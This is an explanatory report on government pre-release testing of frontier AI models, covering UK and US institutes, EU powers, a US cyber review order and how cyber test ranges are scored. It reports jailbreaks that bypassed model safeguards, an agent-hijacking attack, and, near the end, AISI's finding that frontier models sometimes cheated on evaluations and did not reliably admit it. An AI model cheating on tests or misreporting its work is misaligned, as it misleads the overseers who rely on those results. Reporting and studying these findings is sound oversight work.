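The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. This figure can't be used to judge whether AISI has done more testing than CAISI, because CAISI's figure counts evaluations rather than systems.

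AISI tests models' safeguards as well as their dangerous abilities. It found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, but some took its experts far more effort to jailbreak than others. For certain kinds of malicious request, the effort differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. Developers can use such results to see whether their new defences make jailbreaking harder.

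AISI is not a regulator and has no statutory right to test unreleased models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in British AI policy. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access before release, or that anything will be done if AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

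The weakness of that position became clear in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

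Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. It said that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access quickly. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) links the request to three more models launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If AISI did not get these models before the launch, it lost the chance to find problems while the developers could still fix them privately.

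The administration then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on the Telegraph's reporting, dates the news to 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI regained access after 17 days. The Politico and Telegraph reports were also 17 days apart, but Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the Politico report, so the interruption was probably longer.

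No company appears to have started this dispute. AISI had relied on the developers' goodwill, but it turned out to need their government's as well.

### Joint tests

When two governments test a model together, developers save time and each government can check the other's findings. The American and British institutes agreed to cooperate in April 2024. That November they published their first joint pre-release evaluation, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute ran its own tests, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. They published a second evaluation, of OpenAI's o1, in December.

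Separate tests of the same model are useful because small choices in test setup can greatly change a score. One institute may give the model more attempts or better tools than another. If both still find that the model can exploit a certain kind of flaw, the finding probably does not depend on how either set up its test.

Larger groups have worked mostly on methods. In 2025 institutes from Britain, Singapore, Japan, Canada and several other countries ran a joint exercise on AI agents that covered hacking, among other subjects. Its aim was to learn how to test agents consistently across languages and laboratories, not to rank the models. Shared software helps with this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's open-source program for running tests.

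A joint test before release is harder to arrange when one government insists on testing first. If the September policy had lasted, AISI could still have repeated CAISI's work later, but developers would have had less time to act on AISI's findings. Most other countries have no agreement with the leading developers of the kind CAISI announced, so the issue hardly applies to them.

### The European Commission's powers

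On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

Under the Act, the Commission normally starts by asking for documents and information. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it demands access to the model. It can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to determine whether the provider has complied or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. A panel of scientists can prompt such an investigation by issuing an alert.

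The Commission can ask for access to a model through an API, the interface that lets software send requests to the model, or by other technical means, including the source code. It must state the legal basis and reasons for its request and set a deadline. If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce it, limit the model's availability or withdraw the model.

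The European Commission can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. The provider can respond before the Commission fines it, and can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

These powers are much stronger than those of CAISI or AISI, but they may not apply to a model before its release. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no power over a developer's internal tests. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's threshold for "systemic risk", which depends mainly on the computing power used in training. The Commission may therefore know that a powerful model is coming but have to wait for its European launch to examine it.

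The Commission's powers were only four months old in early December, so there is little evidence of how they work in practice. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which may soon provide a first test of these powers.

### Britain considers a legal power

On 19 October the British government sought a legal power of its own by proposing an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment would help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, so any detailed duties are some way off.

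Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. In her account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could fall under the law as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith objects that the government introduced these powers late, leaving Parliament about one day to examine them.

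She also fears that companies would respond by keeping their models out of Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The comparison gives her argument some support, but Britain had no law on access to advanced models at the time, so other rules and ordinary commercial decisions must account for many of the delays.

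A British power would not have solved September's problem by itself, because Anthropic would have faced a legal demand from the British government and a request from the American government to do the opposite. Most of the company's staff and computers are in the United States, and Stan cites a Bloomberg report that the American government had earlier in the year blocked it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company in that position would probably comply with the American request first and dispute the British demand afterwards.

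Telecompaper also reports that the government wants to restrict international information sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance. This would exclude Japan and Singapore, which have joined in AISI's tests. It is unclear from the published summary whether the restriction would cover test results.

### Agreement and legal power compared

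| | Agreement with CAISI or AISI | The Commission's legal power |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Testing can begin before release, as soon as the developer provides the model | The Commission must first make a formal, reasoned request, and probably has to wait for the European launch |
| Depth of access | Can include versions without safeguards and help from the developer's staff | Can include an API and source code, within the terms of the request |
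| Independence | The developer can offer less next time | The Commission does not need the developer's goodwill to open an evaluation |
| If the company refuses | No penalty under the agreement | A fine, and possibly limits on selling the model |

The table understates how much more testers can learn under a voluntary agreement than under legal compulsion. Testers often do not know what to ask for, and an engineer who wants to help may mention that the model performs much better with a particular tool, or that an earlier version behaved strangely. A company that is compelled is more likely to have its lawyers read the request and supply exactly what it specifies.

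Speed can also be a disadvantage of an agreement. The White House needed no new law to interrupt AISI's access, and a developer can end its cooperation just as quickly. The Commission's procedure is slower, but a company cannot cancel it after an embarrassing test result.

Voluntary access and a legal power to demand models can work together. A developer that knows officials could demand a model may prefer to offer it early, on terms it has helped to write. Britain could keep AISI's informal way of working and use a legal power only if a company refused. Companies might then treat AISI's researchers as inspectors and tell them less, which is a reason to give the power to a separate regulator.

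### Why companies agree, and whom the testers depend on

Developers get expert help from these tests at little cost. In September 2025 OpenAI described CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access and continued testing after the launch. It found two security flaws and combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent. The combined attack let an attacker take over the session's computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

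Government testers also know things that companies do not, especially about weapons and foreign intelligence services. Working with NIST is convenient for developers too, because the commerce secretary has made its center, CAISI, industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. A company that cooperates can tell customers and politicians that somebody else has looked at its model, and it may hope that voluntary tests will weaken the case for compulsory ones.

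Critics worry that if a developer can withhold its next model without penalty, an institute has a reason to word its criticism gently or leave out the company's name. AISI's trends report does not compare developers, which is consistent with this worry. But AISI says it wanted to show broad trends, and it did report publicly that it had found weaknesses in every system. No public case shows either institute softening a result to protect its access, though such a case would be hard to see from outside because the public rarely learns what a draft contained.

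In the United States, pressure from politicians may be the more immediate concern. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage CAISI. Cairncross's office also asked companies to keep their models from AISI, so the same officials may oversee American tests and decide when British tests can begin.

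By then the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, says the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The government had fired one director within days of hiring them in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

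Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that it sees a stronger centre as more of a benefit than a threat.

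A budget of $10 million also limits an institute's independence. Testing a large model takes expensive computing power and engineers whom the developers would gladly hire. An institute that cannot afford enough of either has to borrow the developer's computers, accept its advice on how to run the model, or test fewer things. AISI is better placed, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it too pays less than private employers.

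Private auditors that want their contracts renewed would have a financial reason to stay on good terms with the companies they audit, much as a public institute has a reason to protect its access. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Some private evaluators have negotiated the right to publish, which gives outsiders one way to check their work. Governments could similarly fix in their own agreements how many weeks of testing they get, which versions of a model they receive and who may see the results, so that a developer could not quietly restrict any of these after a bad report.

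## The US review of cyber-capable models before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the NSA a leading role in reviewing models that are unusually good at hacking. Ten days later the government used a different legal power to restrict two models already on sale. People have argued ever since about how voluntary the review is.

### Section 3, clause by clause

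Section 3 of the White House order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to set up the process. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of NIST, among others. The section does not mention CAISI.

Clause (a) requires a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well a model can hack. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Read strictly, the clause does not specify who applies this threshold to a particular model, but Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, a legal analysis, and Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* both assume that the NSA does. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate",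 so a company may never learn how close its model came to the threshold. The threshold covers only hacking, so a model that hacks poorly would not qualify even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

Under clause (b), developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building counts as covered. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", subject to rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

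Just Security points out that, under the order's text, the 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, though some press reports describe them as ending with the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a few security firms on 1 October and to everybody on 1 December, the government's access could begin on 1 September, three months before the public gets the model. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the developer and the government could agree to keep it among those partners indefinitely.

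Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. According to Just Security, the administration had little choice, because the order invokes no statute and courts would quickly have blocked a permit system without a statutory basis.

The disclaimer applies only to section 3. Section 5 of the order preserves the authority other laws give federal departments, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer therefore could not use the order to sue if officials kept a model for 40 days instead of 30, although a separate contract might give it grounds to sue.

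An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign, and told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. OpenAI's schedule that summer supports his claim. It released GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 56 days apart. A 90-day review of Astra would have had to start in early June, before anyone outside a small group had used GPT-5.6.

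### The June export controls

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter imposing export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's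 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the concern to work by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

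This is good evidence that the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new, though somebody might still be able to take it further. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, a jailbreak that removed enough of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. Officials who had just learned of one successful bypass had some reason to worry about another. Anthropic replied that the American government, the UK's AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It also argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

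Anthropic then trained a new classifier. The company says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

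Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the decision in words that critics later used. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He added that "a license is no longer required" to export the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. For 18 days, the government had therefore required a licence to export the models under export law, which the order's disclaimer does not cover.

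When the models returned, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, and their safeguards, when those models exceed the state of the art in areas relevant to national security. It also promised to provide staff to work alongside the government's testers, computing power for the testers' research, and its threat reports before publication. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation. The rest went beyond section 3, which contains no request for developers to provide computing power or staff.

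### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June, about a month after OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to the government, two White House offices, the national cyber director's and the science adviser's, asked the company to limit the model's release to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch.

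OpenAI complied on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI judged that the most capable version had not reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous abilities. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, that version found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit, but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot anticipate every way people might use a model.

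Accounts differ on how much the government controlled. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had to approve each customer and that there were only about 20 at launch, restrictions that OpenAI had not expected. Sources cited by Tom's Hardware said that Lutnick had phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without the agencies' approval. Altman wrote that extensive safety tests were "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", teiss reported.

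CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the company released the model publicly two days later. A White House official objected to the phrase, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

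### A finished framework that few people have read

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, its readers or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would see the details. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, was unsure whether the companies had read a final text or a draft, although an official had already told CBS News that it was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

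The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, asked in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question had become urgent after the White House's September request to keep new models from AISI. Outsiders could not tell whether that request came from the framework or was a separate decision. No public version of the framework appears to have come out since.

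Developers of open models have particular reason to want to read the review framework. Anyone can download an open model's weights, and neither the developer nor the government can get them back, so only a review before release can prevent harm. Yet Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text published. Nvidia, which champions open models, attended the August meetings, and Axios reported that participants discussed open models there.

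On 27 August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director wants the agency to have this access. The deputy director did not name the companies taking part. "All" seems to go well beyond the covered models, but the NSA can only find out whether a model crosses the threshold by testing it, so it needs access to many that turn out to fall short.

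The clearest known example of the process is the review of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in the model and would have government agencies test it. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Altman confirmed the government's review the next day in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), calling it a "productive process" and stressing that it was voluntary: "But we of course did it." OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to selected organisations and then to paying users over the following days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

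Only 27 days passed between the August announcement and the release, so the review could have fitted within the 30-day limit. But OpenAI has not said when the government had access to the model, and the limit would not have applied to tests that began earlier under the company's agreement with CAISI. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains at length why the company delayed the model to strengthen its safeguards, but does not mention the American review. The public therefore cannot tell whether officials found a problem, whether OpenAI changed anything as a result, or whether the NSA formally designated Astra as a covered model, although OpenAI's own rating of Critical would make it an obvious candidate.

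Less is known about the rest of the GPT-6 series. The September request concerning AISI implies that American officials tested GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, or planned to. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have confirmed a review of GPT-6.2 Astra under the framework.

| Model | What the government did | Could the company legally refuse? | Known effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed export controls three days after launch | No | Both offline from 12 June; Mythos 5 partly back on 26 June, Fable 5 on 1 July |
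| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit the first release | Yes, on the White House's account | About 20 partners from 26 June; public launch on 9 July |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Had access before the release in July | Yes | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reviewed it before the release in September | Yes | None that OpenAI has attributed to the review |

### Voluntary review or licensing?

The government's case rests first on the text of the order, which describes the framework as "voluntary", sets no penalty for staying out and expressly rules out a licence. Officials imposed the export controls under a separate law, in response to a particular report, and withdrew them once Anthropic had dealt with it. On this view, the government would have had reason to act against Fable 5 even without the order, and a company that declines a review loses only the chance to have experts look at its model.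 In the two months after GPT-5.6, no company complained publicly of being forced into the framework, which fits this account fairly well.

Conner takes the opposing view in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, arguing that the government now acts as a licensing authority. It sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early and affects when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government took Anthropic's best models off the market. Conner treats the June controls as an implicit threat to every later model, which the government does not need to repeat for it to work.

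He cannot prove that fear explains OpenAI's decision. OpenAI gave a different reason, saying that a limited release was the "strongest path to broader availability" within weeks. But the two explanations are similar, because a company that expects cooperation to bring its product to market sooner presumably also expects refusal to delay it.

Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to the lack of rules. He says that under a secret process, the administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or delay one company's model while allowing a competitor's release. He gives no evidence that either has happened, but argues that nobody outside the process would find out if it did.

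Other critics worry less about coercion than about the benefit to large developers, which may like a system that depends on access to officials because they have the most access. Just Security argues that such firms can use the government's approval to make themselves "trusted" and keep competitors out. It cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which urged companies to approach the agencies early to improve their chances of being designated as partners. Altman and Anthropic's managers might reply that they never wanted the government to choose their customers, but a company may dislike a restriction and still gain from it if it burdens smaller rivals more.

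Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a developer who declines to join the order's program can still have its model labeled. "You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense. The NSA could designate a model using tests that its developer can neither see nor contest. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but a bank's lawyers might hesitate to approve a labeled model, and officials could use the list of labeled models to find candidates for export controls.

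There are good reasons to keep the threshold secret, even if the critics are right about coercion. A hacking test loses its value once a developer can train on the answers. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI was worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. A developer that knew the exact pass mark could also tune a model to score just below it. Attackers could use a list of the tasks that the NSA considers most dangerous to decide which skills to look for in the models they can already get.

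All of this justifies hiding the test questions and probably the exact threshold, but it does little to justify hiding the procedure. A company could learn how long a review takes, who may see its model and how to appeal without learning the test questions. The order classifies only the benchmarking process and does not require the White House to publish the framework or to keep it secret. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and wrote that secret, voluntary rules were no way to regulate "the most important tech in the world".

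The dispute would be settled if a company declined a review, released a highly capable model anyway and suffered no consequences. No company is known to have tried. The review is voluntary in law, but until a company tests this, a developer would be taking a considerable risk by relying on it.

### Proposals to put testing into law

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies affected by government intervention in June, have both asked for legislation. On the evening its models went offline, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It repeated the request when the controls ended, asking for rules that apply equally to all leading developers. An OpenAI executive told Politico, as quoted by Just Security, that the company would push for mandatory evaluations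 of advanced systems because no single lab should make such decisions alone. Altman told Axios that he had expected Congress to pass a basic framework after he first testified in 2023. He blamed the delay on the speed of the technology and the difficulty of getting Congress to do "big things".

Anthropic has since drafted its own bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress. Politico published the bill on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise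 enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

The court standard would have mattered in June, because a report that Fable 5 had found a few minor flaws, which cheaper models could also find, would hardly have persuaded a judge that catastrophe was imminent. The standard appeals to Anthropic because it is hard to meet. Anyone worried about an undiscovered jailbreak would see that as a weakness, since attackers might have had the model for weeks by the time the government could prove an imminent catastrophe.

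Conner wants Congress to set clear requirements for the most advanced models and give the president a temporary power to restrict one. The president could act first, but the government would then have to disclose the restriction, the company could challenge it in court, and Congress could override it. He describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this. Several senators had already written to the administration asking for essential information about the framework when Conner urged Congress to hold hearings on the export controls and on GPT-5.6.

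His proposal would apply the safeguards whatever legal authority the government uses, and any testing law would probably need the same condition. Section 3 already rules out a licensing requirement, but that did not help Anthropic because the Commerce Department acted under export law. A statute that set fair rules for testing but left export controls unchanged would have the same gap.

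## How a sandboxed cyber test is built and scored

The NSA keeps its benchmark for covered frontier models secret, but AISI and Irregular, a private company that has tested models for OpenAI, have published a good deal about how they test. Between them, they use short puzzles, simulated company networks, and real software kept in isolation.

### Puzzles with a hidden answer

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, testers hide a "flag", a string of letters and numbers, in a system with a deliberate weakness. The model has to exploit the weakness to read the flag, and a program checks the string. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes Cybench, a public set of 40 such tasks from four hacking competitions. Each task has a description of the goal, starting files and an evaluator that checks the answer.

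AISI has 96 puzzles of its own. They cover skills such as web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts 70 of them by the experience a human would need. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require roughly one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. AISI also reports results for each level, which helps because a model could average 61% on the 70 puzzles without solving any from the two hardest levels.

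Scores on public puzzles can overstate a model's ability because the model may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench for this reason. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's score fell from 100% on the original to 39% on the rebuilt version, though part of the drop may be because the newer flaws are harder to exploit. Irregular avoids the problem by writing most of its challenges in-house.

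Puzzles are easy to run and mark, but they test one skill at a time. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, did well on isolated tasks but completed none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. Its puzzle scores alone would have overstated how dangerous it was.

### Simulated company networks

AISI used to adapt puzzles from public competitions. It switched to building its own cyber ranges because the puzzles were too simple and poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders do (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*).

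AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections.

The steps form a chain, so if a model gets stuck at step 12, the test can't measure whether it could have managed step 20. For example, an early version of Mythos Preview did not finish "Cooling Tower", AISI's range for industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

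AISI's experts planted the vulnerabilities in The Last Ones, so a route to the end always exists. Real attackers have no such guarantee, which is one reason a good score on this range overstates the danger to a well-run company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) introduces Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI developed in consultation with the NCSC. It has stronger security controls and no planted route. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range's design also went through a security review and threat modelling, in which designers work out who might attack and how.

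Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes how its staff build test scenarios from real incidents. They extract the attackers' decisions and turn them into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes and what each step requires, then build a new network to match. Some scenarios include simulated employees, who vary in how easily a model can deceive them, and monitoring tools that respond to the model's actions. Irregular keeps the scenarios private and accepts that no simulation fully reproduces a real organisation's defences or people.

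Scenarios are also hard to compare with one another. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* says that a full operation can take an expert weeks or months, so the company developed a separate method for scoring the difficulty of whole scenarios.

### Real software held in isolation

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes tests on real phones, routers, databases and other software, in which nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. The tester decides three things before the run:

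- **The environment** is the system under attack, including its version and settings.
- **The objective** is the result that counts as success, such as reading a protected file. Reaching it reveals a hidden flag.
- **The configuration** covers the model's starting access, tools, information and budget.

In one challenge, the model starts inside a phone app with no special permissions and has to copy a file from the Downloads folder. It may use any method it can find, but every model starts from the same position.

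Irregular also looks for partial progress. For example, its testers may install an app with an unusual name on a phone whose browser has no legitimate way to list apps. If a model working through the browser mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably found an unknown flaw, even if it never reaches the objective.

Since nobody knows the solution in advance, Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge will be. It sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite bands, then compares these predictions with how models perform. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests the predictions are still rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. GPT-6 Astra also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and neither model solved an Elite challenge. A claim that a model can solve "Hard" challenges therefore calls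 for some caution.

Real software also changes, and a patch can remove the flaw that made a challenge solvable. Once a flaw has been published, finding it may no longer show that a model can discover an unknown one. Irregular freezes the challenges and software versions in a dated "snapshot", but still warns against comparing one model's June result with another's from September, because the flaws may have become public in between.

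### One run, from instruction to log

To run The Last Ones, AISI connects the model to a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The tester also chooses the tools. For example, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes range tests in which every model used the same type of agent software and Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing programs.

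AISI tells the model to attack and gives it access to the network. Because the model doesn't have to break in, the test overstates the danger to a company with a well-protected perimeter. Mistakes in the starting position also affect the results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start on Zero Energy.

The model then works in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Each step uses tokens. AISI allows up to 100 million per run on The Last Ones, and has used limits of 2.5 million and 50 million on its puzzles. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint work in which Irregular instead limited runs to 1,000 turns, or rounds of the loop. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI used a tool that compresses the history of a long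 run.

The run ends when the model reaches the goal or uses up its budget. The tester must decide how many times to repeat the run. AISI has released a program called optstop that repeats each test until the estimate of its result is precise enough.

Finally, the log records the model's actions and whatever reasoning the tester can see. A flag proves that the model obtained the answer, but not that it hacked the intended target to get it. It might have found a solution online or got the answer out of the testing software. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts such actions as cheating if they fall outside the task's scope or break its rules.

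Every model in that analysis sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating. AISI uses a second AI model to search the logs, and its staff also review them by hand before publishing results. It believes no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores, but says its AI monitor may miss cases.

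Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. Counting every detected attempt as a failure could understate its ability, because the model might have solved the task without cheating if the shortcut had been closed.

### Scoring five attempts

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a ten-step cyber range. Each attempt is limited to 20 million tokens, and a million tokens cost one dollar.

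| Attempt | Steps completed | Tokens used | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 million | Success |
| 2 | 4 | 20 million | Out of tokens |
| 3 | 10 | 18 million | Success |
| 4 | 7 | 20 million | Out of tokens |
| 5 | 4 | 10 million | The model gave up |

The **success rate** is two out of five, or 40%, and the **average number of steps completed** is seven. The average gives credit for partial progress but treats all steps as equally important. An intruder who stops after seven steps may have got nothing of value, or may already have copied the customer database.

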